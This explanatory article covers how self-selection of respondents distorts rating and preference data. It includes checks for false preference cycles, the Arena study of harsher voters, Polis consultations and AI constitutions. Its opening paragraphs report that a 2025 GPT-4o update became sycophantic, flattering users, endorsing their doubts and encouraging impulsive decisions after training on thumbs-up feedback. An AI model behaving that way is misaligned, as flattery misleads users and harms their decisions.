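User ratings affect the models that people use. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

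OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

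This account shows that a major developer trained on thumbs data, but not that the ratings were inconsistent or that the people who pressed the buttons differed from those who didn't. Users who didn't rate may also like flattery, in which case ratings from everyone would have pushed the model in the same direction.

OpenAI also used thumbs data to help decide whether to release the update. Before launch, it gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and their usage. The results looked good, and OpenAI released the update even though some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. If the people who press the buttons differ from other users, a trial that relies on the same buttons is unlikely to reveal the difference.

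## Telling false inconsistency from real

A trial that uses the same feedback buttons as the original data can't show whether the people who press them are unusual. A useful check must give different results depending on which explanation is true. An analyst can run four such checks, starting with those that need only existing records and ending with one that needs new answers.

### Rival explanations

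Sampling noise, like selection, can cause a cycle, a contradiction or a falling rating. If three items are equally popular and different people vote on each pair, every contest is a coin toss. Two of the eight possible combinations of winners are cycles, so a quarter of such triples will form a cycle by chance. Ten equally popular items contain 120 triples, about 30 of which would look cyclic.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) warn in *Transitivity of Preferences* that chance cycles are especially likely when shares are near one half, as they may be when people must choose between two things they like equally. Noise is unlikely to explain the cycle in the council's polls, because the 95 per cent intervals for the winners' shares all lie above 50 per cent, running from 53 to 67 in two polls and from 60 to 74 in the third. An analyst who searches many triples for a cycle needs a stricter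 joint test, because some triples will pass this check by luck.

The population may also have a real Condorcet cycle, in which every individual's preferences are transitive but the majority preferences form a cycle. Or some individuals may be intransitive themselves, and a minority of such people can be enough to produce a majority cycle. Suppose 20 per cent of people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, while the rest split evenly between the rankings A > B > C and C > B > A. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 60 per cent.

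Raters' standards can change too. Someone who gave a phone four stars last year may give the same phone three stars now. This affects ratings and approvals more than choices between two items, because choosing the better one doesn't require a fixed idea of what is good enough.

Finally, the items or the questions may have changed. An AI company can replace a model without changing its name, and Chen and colleagues cite research that found differences in behaviour between the March and June 2023 versions of the model behind ChatGPT. This can produce a cycle if A beats B in January, B beats C in February and an improved C beats A in March. In *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) don't count this as a cyclic preference, because the items' scores changed between comparisons.

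### Step 1: Compare the people who answered each question

The analyst starts by listing what is known about the respondents to each question, such as when they joined, which language they use and how they voted before. The most useful characteristics are related to the answer and were recorded before the question was asked. In the Xbox study, party and past vote revealed a change in the sample that was not visible in age, sex and education.

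The next step is to work out how much the difference between the pools could matter. If the pool consists of two groups whose opinions stay the same, then

change in the result = change in one group's share of the respondents × difference in opinion between the groups

Suppose the council repeats a poll and support for leaving the street open rises by 27 percentage points. Shopkeepers cast 30 per cent of the votes in the first poll and 50 per cent in the second, and they are 60 points more likely than other residents to want the street open. The change in who voted accounts for 0.2 × 60 = 12 points. The other 15 points must come from a change of opinion, noise, or a difference between the voters that the council didn't record.

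A difference between pools is a reason to suspect that selection caused the inconsistency, but doesn't prove it. On Arena, later newcomers were harsher than earlier ones. Chen and colleagues looked only at each voter's first recorded vote and compared verdicts on the same pair of unchanged models. The chance that a newcomer rejected both answers rose by 1.25 percentage points with each later month of arrival. A newcomer in August 2024 was 11.6 points more likely to reject both than a newcomer in May 2023.

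The raters who joined early may have been enthusiasts, and those who joined later sceptics. Or the later raters may have been the same kind of people but had already used better AI elsewhere. Comparing newcomers with one another can't distinguish between these explanations.

Finding no demographic difference between two pools of raters doesn't rule out selection either. The pools can match on age, sex and education and still differ in the trait that determines their answers, as surveys on volunteering showed.

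### Step 2: Keep the same respondents

A stronger check is to look only at people who answered all the questions. If a cycle disappears in this group, and the group is large enough that noise is an unlikely explanation, differences between the pools of raters probably produced the cycle.

Suppose the council's town has 100,000 adults, with the same response rates as before, and each resident decides separately whether to answer each poll. About 240 A-first residents and 480 C-first residents will answer all three. Among these 720 people, C beats B, B beats A and C beats A, each by two to one. The cycle disappears, so the analyst can conclude it was spurious.

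But this group's ranking is the reverse of the one most of the town holds. The group includes only people who answered the A–C poll, and C-first residents answered that poll at three times the rate of the others. Keeping the respondents fixed can therefore show that a cycle is false without showing what the population wants.

If the cycle remains, the analyst can look at each person's answers. If the group's answers form a cycle but hardly any individual's do, the group has a Condorcet cycle, although the wider population may not. If about a quarter of people give cyclic answers, the raters may be clicking at random, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers to three comparisons are cycles.

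This check requires user identifiers, which compar:IA's data lack, and enough people who answered more than one question.

### Rising standards on Arena

Keeping the same respondents also helps when studying changes over time, by comparing each person's later answers with their earlier ones. The Arena study by Chen and colleagues is a good example because the researchers tested most of the rival explanations against one another.

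The researchers analysed 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on 2,231 different pairs of models that should not have changed. Some of the models were dated versions that companies offer as fixed, and others were open models whose developers had published fixed weights. The researchers compared the votes on each pair only with votes on the same pair in other months, so the arrival of better or worse models couldn't directly affect the result.

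The share of votes rejecting both answers averaged 17.1 per cent and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. Between these periods, the share rose in all fourteen pairs, and from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall.

A changing pool of voters was a plausible explanation. Arena had grown quickly, and 92 per cent of the votes in the study came from 2024. Earlier research had also traced falling product ratings to differences between early and late buyers. But a changing pool alone would not have made individual voters harsher.

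Individual voters did become harsher. Among 24,508 voters followed for at least a month, rejections rose by 1.90 points a month when the researchers compared each voter only with themselves. In 3,437 cases, the same voter judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, and there the rise was 2.30 points a month. The 2.30 figure rests on only 11,642 votes and has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, so it may not really differ from the other two. But both within-voter figures are well above zero, so a changing pool of voters can't explain the whole rise.

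The researchers identified voters by network address, so one "voter" may be hundreds of students at the same university. A new intake of students would then look like one person whose standards had changed.

Repeat voters are also a selected group. They made up 6 per cent of the identifiers but cast 29 per cent of the votes, and people who return to a site that compares AI models may become more critical than people who visit once. The rise was 1.50 points a month after allowing for the number of votes a person had already cast. The within-voter figures show that returning voters became harsher, but they can't measure how much one-time visitors' standards changed.

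If visitors began asking harder questions, rejections could rise even if nobody's standards changed, so the researchers controlled for language, difficulty and whether a question involved code or mathematics. This reduced the rise only slightly, to 1.63 points a month. For easy English questions with no follow-up, the rise was 1.30 points a month. The data contain no text, so the researchers couldn't compare verdicts on identical questions. For questions that Arena had flagged as frequently repeated, the estimate was similar but too uncertain to rule out no rise.

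A company might also run a fixed model with different settings. This would often change the length of its answers, so the researchers looked separately at models whose answer length stayed stable. Rejections of these models rose by 1.16 points a month. Developers changed the voting page 56 times during the study, but rejections also rose between those changes.

Two further patterns fit a change in standards. In 2024, the stronger model's share of clear wins stayed flat (with a margin of error of about ±2 points for the whole period), while the share of rejections rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share had fallen in the first months of the study, when there were few votes and few models, so the evidence for a stable ranking applies mainly to the later period.

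Rejections increased significantly for 17 of the 18 models with the most data, by an average of 1.40 points a month. The average rise fell to 0.19 points when the researchers subtracted each month's general harshness, which they estimated for each model from pairs that didn't include it. Votes on those pairs would not reflect a fault in the excluded model, but they could reflect a change in the pool of voters, so the comparison within voters was necessary.

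The study can't establish why standards rose. Voters may have demanded better answers, or they may have read the same answers more closely and found more flaws. The average strength of the models on Arena rose almost linearly over time, so the study can't separate the effect of seeing better models from the effect of anything else that grew over the same months.

### Step 3: Test the triangle inequality

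An analyst who has only the totals for each pair can use the triangle inequality to check whether one fixed pool of people with transitive preferences could have produced them.

Take three statements: A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Someone with a strict ranking can't agree with all three, because that would be a cycle. Nor can they reject all three, because that would be a cycle in the opposite direction. Everyone must therefore agree with either one or two of them. Averaged over any pool of such people,

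1 ≤ share for A over B + share for B over C + share for C over A ≤ 2

People who rank the items A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B agree with two of the statements. People with any of the other three rankings agree with one. The sum is therefore one plus the share of the pool that holds any of the first three rankings.

In the council's polls, the shares are 60, 60 and 67 per cent, so the sum is 1.87 and the false cycle passes the test. If everyone in the town had voted, the sum would have been 1.60.

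Now suppose A-first residents answer the A–B and B–C polls at three times the rate of C-first residents, and C-first residents still answer the A–C poll at three times the rate of A-first residents. The shares become 82, 82 and 67 per cent, and the sum is 2.30. No fixed pool of people who always vote by their own rankings could produce a sum that high. With 200 votes in each poll, the standard error of the sum would be about 0.05, so noise would be very unlikely to explain it.

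In this example, the polls fail the test only if A-first residents answer the A–B and B–C polls at more than 1.33 times the rate of C-first residents. More generally, a cycle passes the test whenever the three winners average two thirds of the vote or less, so the test will often miss selection that is just strong enough to create a cycle.

Choices can also fail the test without forming a cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine an academic adviser who chooses where to meet a student. The adviser picks the alumni centre over the library 90 per cent of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90 per cent of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70 per cent of the time. The adviser therefore picks the coffee shop over the alumni centre 30 per cent of the time, and the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which exceeds the limit of 2. Given the first two rates, an adviser who ranked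 the places consistently on each occasion, even if the ranking changed from day to day, would choose the alumni centre over the coffee shop at least 80 per cent of the time.

Satisfying the inequality does not prove anything about who answered. Si (2026) calculates in *Is Complexity the Problem?* that about two thirds of all possible combinations of three shares satisfy it. Pooling groups can also hide failures. If one group's shares sum to 2.3 and an equally large group's shares sum to 0.7, both groups fail, but the pooled shares sum to 1.5 and pass.

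Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found something similar in the choices of AI models. They asked five language models which of two moral violations was worse, using twelve sets of scenarios. Only 13 of the 60 resulting sets of choices fitted any mixture of rankings. When the researchers averaged each model's choices over the twelve sets, four of the five models passed this test, including Google's Gemini, which had failed on every individual set. An analyst with enough data should therefore run the test on each month, topic or group as well as on the total.

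Failure is more informative, but it doesn't always mean the pool changed. Random errors alone won't make a fixed pool fail if people make fewer errors when the gap between two items is larger, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Si shows that the limits widen to 0.5 and 2.5 if some pairs are harder to compare for reasons unrelated to that gap. Suppose everyone ranks three health insurance plans in the order A, B, C. They easily see that A beats B and B beats C, but A and C differ in so many ways that people choose between them at random. The sum is then 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. The council's sum of 2.30 could therefore come from a single pool of people with transitive preferences who find one comparison confusing.

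A poor fit to a single scale of scores is weaker evidence of inconsistency than a failed triangle test. In a snack experiment that Si reanalysed, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84 per cent of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58 per cent of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61 per cent of the time. On a single scale, KitKat's lead over fruit snacks should have been the largest. But people chose fruit snacks over KitKat 39 per cent of the time, so the choices pass the triangle test, with a sum of 0.84 + 0.58 + 0.39 = 1.81, below the limit of 2. A mixture of rankings fits them exactly. For example, 58 per cent of people could like both chocolate snacks better than fruit snacks, 39 per cent could like both less, and 3 per cent could put fruit snacks in between.

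With more than three items, the analyst applies the triangle inequality to every triple. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), a companion paper to *Transitivity of Preferences*, explains that for up to five items, shares that satisfy every triangle inequality fit some mixture of rankings. Five items require 20 inequalities. With six or more items, the shares must meet further conditions, and for eight items there are at least 488 million conditions in total. A computer can instead check whether any mixture of rankings reproduces the shares.

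Singh and Davidov offer a different tool, which splits comparison data into a part that follows a ranking and a cyclic part. It measures the size of the cyclic part but can't tell whether the cycles come from people's preferences or from a change in who answered.

### The dispute over intransitive individuals

Psychologists have used the same inequality to ask whether a single person can have cyclic preferences. The debate began with an experiment Amos Tversky published in 1969. He used five gambles in which a higher prize came with a lower chance of winning. He expected some people's choices to form a cycle because they would ignore small differences in the odds and choose the bigger prize between neighbouring gambles, but choose the better odds between the two extremes.

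Tversky gave eighteen students a preliminary test and kept the eight whose answers showed this pattern. They then chose one gamble from each of the ten pairs, 20 times per pair. He concluded that five of the eight were intransitive, because their most frequent choices formed cycles.

Regenwetter and colleagues object that a person's most frequent choices can form a cycle even if the person is transitive on every occasion. In another of their examples, an adviser teaches in a different building on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays and always chooses whichever meeting place is nearer to that day's classroom. Over a term, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. The cycle arises as it does in Condorcet's paradox, with three teaching days in place of three groups of voters.

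When they applied the triangle inequality to Tversky's data, six of his eight participants violated it, but only one by clearly more than chance. In their own experiment, 18 students who had not been selected for inconsistency made the same kind of repeated choices with three sets of gambles. One student violated the inequality significantly, on two of the three sets. They also reanalysed 107 sets of data pooled across participants and found four significant violations, about as many as chance would produce.

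Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, replied that this method can miss intransitivity altogether. Suppose someone answers three questions in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and in the other 34 they reverse all three preferences. Every round is a cycle, but the three shares are 66 per cent each and sum to 1.98, which passes. Someone who alternated between three ordinary rankings could produce almost the same shares. Birnbaum therefore recommends analysing each person's whole pattern of answers, as step 2 requires.

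Birnbaum also questioned the assumption that a person's repeated answers are independent draws from a fixed mixture of rankings. For 15 of the 18 students in the newer experiment, answers agreed more between nearby rounds than between distant ones, so their preferences had probably drifted during the experiment. But he agrees that there is little evidence of intransitive individuals. In an earlier study of 327 people choosing between similar gambles, he and a colleague estimated that only about 1 per cent were truly intransitive on one set of three gambles.

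Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reached a higher figure. They reanalysed Tversky's experiment and four repetitions of it, with 116 participants in all, to test models in which people compare gambles one feature at a time, for instance by weighing the difference in prizes against the difference in odds. Such models can predict cycles. Models that break the triangle inequality had the best support for 15.5 per cent of participants by one statistical method and 23.3 per cent by another.

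Tversky's experiment and one of the repetitions followed up only participants who seemed likely to be intransitive. In the three experiments that tested everyone, 11 of the 77 people (14 per cent) counted as intransitive by one method and 20 (26 per cent) by the other. The results varied widely between experiments. Among the 18 students Regenwetter and colleagues tested, none counted as intransitive by the first method and one by the second.

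All these experiments used gambles designed to provoke cycles, so the rates are weak evidence about preferences between street plans or AI answers. But the experiments do show that an analyst can't assume everyone is transitive. A fifth of a pool could produce a cycle in the pooled preferences if those people all had the same cyclic preferences and everyone else was evenly divided.

### Step 4: Ask a random subsample again

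Collecting new answers can resolve much of what existing records leave unclear. An analyst can draw a random sample from the widest list of people available, ask everyone in the sample every question, and follow up until most of them reply. If the list contains only people who answered before, the sample can still reveal inconsistency caused by different people answering different questions, but it can't show what people who aren't on the list think.

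The random sample can be small if the suspected error is large. Full closure got 33 per cent in the council's A–C poll, although 60 per cent of the town prefers it to leaving the street open. If the council persuaded 50 randomly chosen residents to answer, the standard error would be about 7 points, so the 27-point gap would be nearly four standard errors. Those 50 answers would give a better estimate of the town's preference than 18,000 votes from people who chose to take part.

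Some people won't reply. Suppose a fifth of the sample doesn't, and 60 per cent of the rest prefer full closure. Support in the whole sample would be 48 per cent if all those who didn't reply opposed it, and 68 per cent if they all favoured it. Leaving sampling error aside, the council could conclude that the original 33 per cent was far too low, but not that full closure would win.

The analyst should also ask at least one question twice, with other questions in between. Birnbaum uses this to separate errors from real preferences. If people choose the wrong option with probability e, and their errors are independent, they contradict themselves when they make an error on exactly one of the two occasions:

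share who reverse their answer = 2 × e × (1 − e)

If 18 per cent of people reverse their answer, the error rate is 10 per cent. In the study of 327 people, the error rate ranged from 4 to 13 per cent, depending on the pair of gambles.

The error rate also shows how many individual cycles to expect from transitive people. Someone who ranks the items A, B, C gives cyclic answers by making an error only on A and C, or by making errors on both of the other pairs but not on A and C. If all three questions have the same error rate, the chance of this is

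(1 − e)² × e + e² × (1 − e) = e × (1 − e)

The share of people expected to give cyclic answers by mistake is half the share who reverse their answer when a question is repeated. If 18 per cent reverse their answer, about 9 per cent will give cyclic answers by mistake. In that case, if 20 per cent of a large sample give cyclic answers, some of them probably have intransitive preferences. When error rates differ between questions, the analyst needs to repeat each question to estimate its error rate, as Birnbaum's full method allows.

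How long to wait before repeating a question depends on the explanation being tested. Repeating it after a few minutes reveals careless answers, while waiting months also reveals changes of mind. In one experiment that Birnbaum describes, a few people followed one ranking perfectly through at least two rounds of questions and later followed the opposite ranking just as perfectly, which random errors would almost never produce.

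A test for changed standards must use exactly the same items each time. An AI model could answer the old questions differently if asked again, so the researcher should save the original answers and show those. Chen and colleagues suggest asking the same people to rate saved answers at intervals, recording each time which answer is better and whether each one is acceptable. If people's choices stay the same but they accept fewer answers, their standards have probably risen.

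### Reading the results

| What the analyst finds | What it implies | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The winners' shares are close to 50 per cent | Chance could have produced the cycle | Whether a larger sample would show a cycle |
| Known differences between the pools account for the whole gap | Selection is the leading explanation | Whether opinions changed as well |
| The cycle disappears among people who answered every question | Differences between the pools probably caused it | The population's true ranking |
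| The same people still form a cycle, but few give cyclic answers individually | The group has a Condorcet cycle | Whether the whole population has one |
| Clearly more people give cyclic answers than their error rate predicts | Some individuals are probably intransitive | Whether there are enough of them to cause the group's cycle |
| The three shares add up to clearly less than 1 or more than 2 | The answers don't come from one fixed pool of transitive people who find all pairs equally easy to compare | Whether the cause is selection, a hard comparison or intransitive people |
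| The three shares add up to between 1 and 2 | Nothing is ruled out | Every explanation, including selection |
| The same people accept fewer of the same saved items, but their choices between them don't change | Standards have risen | Why they rose |
| Ratings fall for one item but not for unchanged items judged by the same people | The item or the way people use it has probably changed | Which of the two changed |
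| A random sample with few refusals gives a clearly different result from the original respondents at about the same time | The original respondents were unrepresentative | Which of their characteristics mattered |

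## Collecting preferences and values so that the topic does not pick the respondents

The council could have avoided its false cycle by sending every resident one form with all three comparisons. Shopkeepers might still have returned it more often than everyone else, so making the answers representative takes more work, and the organiser has to plan most of it before collecting any answers.

### Invitations that leave out the topic

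People can't choose a survey by its topic if they learn the topic only after agreeing to take part. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the organisers kept the survey's description vague in their emails to AI researchers, so as not to attract a particular kind of participant. They also offered everyone $50, after finding in a small pilot group that the reward substantially raised the response rate. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15 per cent) responded.

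A vague invitation prevents people from declining because of the topic, but they may still decline for other reasons. The 85 per cent who did not take part may have been too busy, and busy researchers may have different expectations of AI. An organiser also has to reveal a sensitive topic before asking about it, and some people will then leave. But the organiser will know who left and when, which isn't known for people who ignore an advertisement.

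Many organisers still advertise the topic. In the second phase of the experiment in *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), the researchers invited people to "Vote on proposals for how to make workers' lives better!" Someone who thinks workers' lives are already easy might well ignore the invitation.

### Random questions and a common core

After people agree to take part, the organiser can assign their questions at random, as the survey of AI researchers did. If 2,000 people each receive 10 randomly chosen questions out of 50, about 400 people receive any given question. Those 400 may not resemble the population, but they differ only by chance from the 400 who receive another question. Random assignment no longer ensures this if people can skip topics that bore them.

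*Beyond Preferences* (2026) compared two AI constitutions, which are lists of written principles for a model's behaviour. It randomly assigned 51 people from the recruitment platform Prolific to judge both constitutions as wholes and 50 to judge six individual principles each. If people liked a constitution but not its principles, self-selection by topic would be unlikely to explain this, although chance could produce sizeable differences between groups this small.

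Random assignment makes it hard to check whether individuals are consistent. If each of the 2,000 people is randomly assigned 10 of the 50 questions, only about 73 will receive both questions in a given pair, and about 12 will receive all three in a given triple. An analyst looking for individual cycles needs a core set of questions that everyone answers. If five of each person's ten questions belong to the core, each of the other 45 questions gets about 220 respondents instead of 400.

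*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset in which 3,603 paid annotators in five countries chose among four AI answers, both to preset questions and to questions of their own. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 questions, whereas in PRISM each question had one judge. Disagreement among people judging the same question can't come from their having asked different things. But ten people are too few to estimate what share of a country prefers an answer, because the standard error is about 16 percentage points.

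The paper on this dataset also notes that people can express a preference only among the options they are given. Someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit, can't show that by choosing between an apple and a banana. The researchers found that AI models tend to give answers with similar values, so they asked one model to write several answers that represented different values. In a simulation, an AI judge picked answers according to one set of values, such as traditional ones. Models trained on its choices among these varied answers reflected those values better than the original model in about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. For models trained on its choices among ordinary answers, most results were close to 50 per cent.

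### What extra pay buys

Paying people to answer a survey can make the sample worse, as a Norwegian experiment shows, even though it should bring in those who don't care about the topic. In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) studied a survey about work during the first COVID-19 lockdown. Statistics Norway drew a random sample of 10,000 adults and invited most of them to answer online. It randomly assigned them a chance, from 0 to 10 per cent, of winning a card worth about $110. Participation rose from 46 per cent without a reward to 52 per cent with the two highest chances.

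The researchers also had employment and earnings records for everyone sampled, including people who never replied. These records showed that people drawn in by higher rewards were even less like the nonparticipants than those who took part for lower rewards. Reminders instead made the participants more like the nonparticipants. Dutz and colleagues argue that some nonparticipants had seen the invitation and thought the reward too small, while others had never seen it, and that these two groups differed from participants in opposite ways. Adjusting for many known characteristics did little to reduce the bias.

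Organisers without such records can still vary the pay at random and compare the answers. Suppose the council offers a voucher to a random half of the residents it invites. Without the voucher, 46 per cent reply and 40 per cent of them favour closing the street. With it, 52 per cent reply and 42 per cent favour closure. If the voucher changes nobody's opinion and puts nobody off, then

support among people who reply only for the voucher = (0.52 × 0.42 − 0.46 × 0.40) ÷ (0.52 − 0.46) = 57 per cent

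A two-point difference in the totals therefore implies a 17-point difference between the people who needed paying and those who didn't. But chance could easily produce a two-point difference even with 5,000 invitations in each half, so this test works only if the survey or the bias is large. The council also can't assume that the people who still didn't reply think like those who replied for the voucher, because the equivalent groups in Norway didn't resemble each other.

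How an organiser pays respondents also affects the cost. Rao (2020), in *Cost effectiveness of pre- and post-paid incentives for mail survey response*, reports a postal survey of 1,000 Chicago households. Putting a two-dollar note in the envelope produced a 48.5 per cent response rate and cost $15.35 per completed form. Promising a $20 gift card produced a 42.4 per cent response rate and cost $34.40 per completed form. Rao didn't test which payment gave the more representative answers.

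### Skips, refusals and identifiers

A missing answer can mean that the person never received the question, saw it and skipped it, left before reaching it, or refused the whole survey. Unless the organiser records which of these happened, nobody can later estimate response propensities. Keeping these records takes little effort if the software does it from the start, but people who dislike being watched may drop out.

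The organiser should also give each participant a random code that stays the same across sessions, so that an analyst can compare a person's answers over time without knowing their name. The codes don't guarantee anonymity, because a long series of answers about work, religion and politics may be enough to identify someone. Asking people to log in also discourages casual visitors, who may be the uninterested people the organiser most needs.

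### Asking the people who declined

*Worst Case Resistance Testing* (2023) repeats a warning from earlier research that nobody can correct the bias from nonparticipation without collecting data from the people who didn't take part. The organiser doesn't have to reach all of them. Of the 1,000 adults in the council's town, 180 voted in the A–C poll and 820 did not. If the council picks 82 of the nonvoters at random and visits them at home, about 54 will prefer A and 28 will prefer C.

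Each person visited represents ten nonvoters, so the council can estimate that 540 nonvoters prefer A. Adding the 60 residents who voted for A gives 600 out of 1,000, which is the correct figure. The standard error is about 4 percentage points. The estimate becomes less certain if some of the 82 refuse again.

*A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) proposes a cheaper method than visits. It uses only data from respondents and compares those who answered early with those who answered late. This works if late respondents are a good guide to what the remaining nonrespondents think. The Norwegian results are a reason for caution, because people who answered after a reminder differed from those who answered for more money.

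### A worked budget

Suppose a researcher has $16,800 to find out how people rank three items. Recruiting a person costs $15, close to Rao's lowest figure, and each comparison costs $1, for two minutes' work at $30 an hour. The researcher can ask each person to make one comparison or to compare all three pairs twice.

| | One comparison each | Six linked comparisons each |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per person | $16 | $21 |
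| People | 1,050 | 800 |
| Answers | 1,050 | 4,800 |
| People who judge each pair | 350 | 800 |
| Standard error for each pair | 2.7 points | 1.8 points or less |
| People whose answers could show an individual cycle | None | 800 |
| People who answer the same question twice | None | 800 |

The linked design is better on every measure except the number of people, because recruiting a person costs fifteen times as much as asking another question. On a website where recruitment is free, the same money would buy either 16,800 single answers or six answers each from 2,800 people. The standard error would be 0.7 points for the single answers and 0.9 for the sets of six. That difference is small compared with the 27-point error that selection caused in the council's poll.

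Answers from the same person also tend to resemble one another, which matters if the researcher pools different questions into one average, for instance to decide which of two AI models people prefer overall. Survey statisticians allow for this with the formula

equivalent number of independent answers = total answers ÷ (1 + (answers per person − 1) × correlation between one person's answers)

If each person makes six different comparisons and the correlation between answers from the same person is 0.3, the 4,800 answers give as much information as 1,920 independent ones. They give more information than the 1,050 single answers unless the correlation is above about 0.7.

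Reducing the linked design from 800 people to 700 would save $2,100, which would pay for 42 home visits to people who declined if each visit cost $50. The standard error for each pair would rise only from 1.8 to 1.9 points. The visits are a better use of the money if the researcher has any reason to think those who declined hold different views.

### How Polis collects opinions

When an organiser asks the public about values, the participants often write some of the questions. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) gives three reasons why such data have gaps: participants come and go, new ideas keep arriving, and eventually there are too many for one person to consider. Polis, a free program that governments and campaigners use for public consultations, was built for these conditions. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, explains how it works:

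1. The convener, who runs the consultation, writes some opening statements and decides whom to invite.
2. Each participant sees one statement at a time and chooses "agree", "disagree" or "pass". Participants can't choose which statement comes next, but they can stop whenever they like.
3. Participants can add statements of their own. The convener can approve or reject these, and Polis automatically counts the author as agreeing.
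4. A routing formula sets each statement's chance of appearing next.
5. The software places participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together, and divides them into two to five opinion groups.

The formula for a statement's priority in step 4 is

priority = [(1 − pass rate) × agree rate × (1 + extremity) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−votes ÷ 5))]²

The agree rate is (agree votes + 1) ÷ (all votes + 2), and Polis calculates the pass rate the same way. Extremity is higher for statements that divide the groups, and the last term gives more weight to statements with few votes. Suppose two statements have the same extremity and ten votes each. If everyone agreed with the first and disagreed with the second, their agree rates are 11/12 and 1/12. Squaring the ratio of these rates makes the first statement 121 times as likely to appear next.

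Later participants will therefore seldom see a statement that early participants rejected, so most of its votes may come from people who arrived early or kept voting for a long time. Polis gave statements equal priority instead of using this formula until January 2018, and did so again from March 2025 to July 2026 because of a bug.

### What happened in 119 conversations

Gelauff analysed the votes from 119 Polis conversations, each with at least 100 recorded voters. The median conversation had 332 participants and 128 statements. In 48 conversations, most participants answered nearly every statement available to them, usually because the convener had approved few new ones. In another 64, the list of statements was too long to finish.

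Participants spent the same time voting in short conversations, where they could finish the list of statements, as in long ones, where they couldn't. The median was 226 seconds in the first session. They cast 33 votes in the short conversations and 27 in the long ones. The median participant answered 93 per cent of the available statements in the short conversations and 15 per cent in the long ones. Gelauff suggests that people may try harder when they can see the end of the list, although conveners didn't assign the two lengths at random. The percentages are based on estimates of which statements were available, because Polis's exported data don't record what each person saw.

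The median long conversation had 208 statements. If two participants each answered a random 15 per cent of them, they would have fewer than five in common on average. With so few, an analyst would struggle to check whether the same people support two related proposals. Polis also recognises people by a browser cookie, so someone who returns on another device counts as a new person. By that measure, only 8.5 per cent came back for a second session.

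Conveners strongly influenced what people voted on. They wrote a median of 23 opening statements and, in 61 per cent of conversations, added more later. In the long conversations, they rejected 45 per cent of the statements participants submitted. Rejected statements had received more passes than comparable ones but not clearly more disagreement, so conveners may mostly have removed unclear statements rather than unpopular ones.

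The number of opinion groups depends partly on the software. Polis always finds at least two groups, even if everyone agrees. It also starts each update of the map from the previous result, so the order in which votes arrive can affect the outcome. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number changed in 42 of 112 conversations. Neither number is necessarily right, but a headline that the public has split into three camps may partly reflect the order of the votes.

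### How a set of principles can contradict itself

Suppose an AI company runs an open Polis conversation to write rules for its assistant. Half of the 1,000 participants want the assistant to answer dangerous questions frankly, and the other half want it to refuse. The statement "The assistant should answer dangerous questions frankly" appears on the first day, when a programmers' forum shares the link. "The assistant should refuse dangerous questions" appears in the second week, after a parents' newsletter has shared the link.

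180 people who want frankness and 20 who want caution vote on the first statement. On the second, 20 people who want frankness and 180 who want caution vote. Each statement receives 90 per cent agreement, so a company that adopts every statement with more than two-thirds agreement would adopt both. If all 1,000 people had voted on both statements, each would have received 50 per cent agreement and the company would have adopted neither.

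*Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) notes that late statements may get too few votes for an algorithm to guarantee fair representation, and suggests a deadline for submitting them. After the deadline, the convener could ask everyone to vote on the full list, or on a core set of related statements. This second vote would remove the contradiction if the same people came back, but Gelauff's figures suggest that few people return unless the convener pays them or follows up with them.

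### The constitution that a thousand Americans helped write

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis with a recruited sample. A survey company supplied 1,002 US adults chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The participants submitted 1,127 statements, and moderation reduced the full list to 275. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one. They cast 38,252 votes, so the average participant judged no more than about a seventh of the final list.

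Recruiting through a survey company prevents the most enthusiastic people from dominating the vote, but the researchers then selected people by topic. They admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In pilots without this filter, they had received more junk submissions. They assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But hearing of ChatGPT takes much less interest than reading about AI and discussing it, and people who avoid the subject may want different things from a chatbot.

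To choose principles, Huang and colleagues used a score called group-aware consensus:

consensus score = share agreeing in group 1 × share agreeing in group 2

Polis found two opinion groups, and the researchers adopted statements that scored at least 0.723. A statement that one group loves and the other rejects scores close to zero. If Polis put frank and cautious people in separate groups, the 0.723 cutoff would exclude both of the company's contradictory statements.

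The groups might instead divide along political lines, with frank and cautious people split equally between them. Each statement would then receive 90 per cent in both groups and score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so both statements would pass. With full participation, each would score only 0.25. An imbalance this large is unlikely in a recruited sample, where people don't arrive in waves from different websites.

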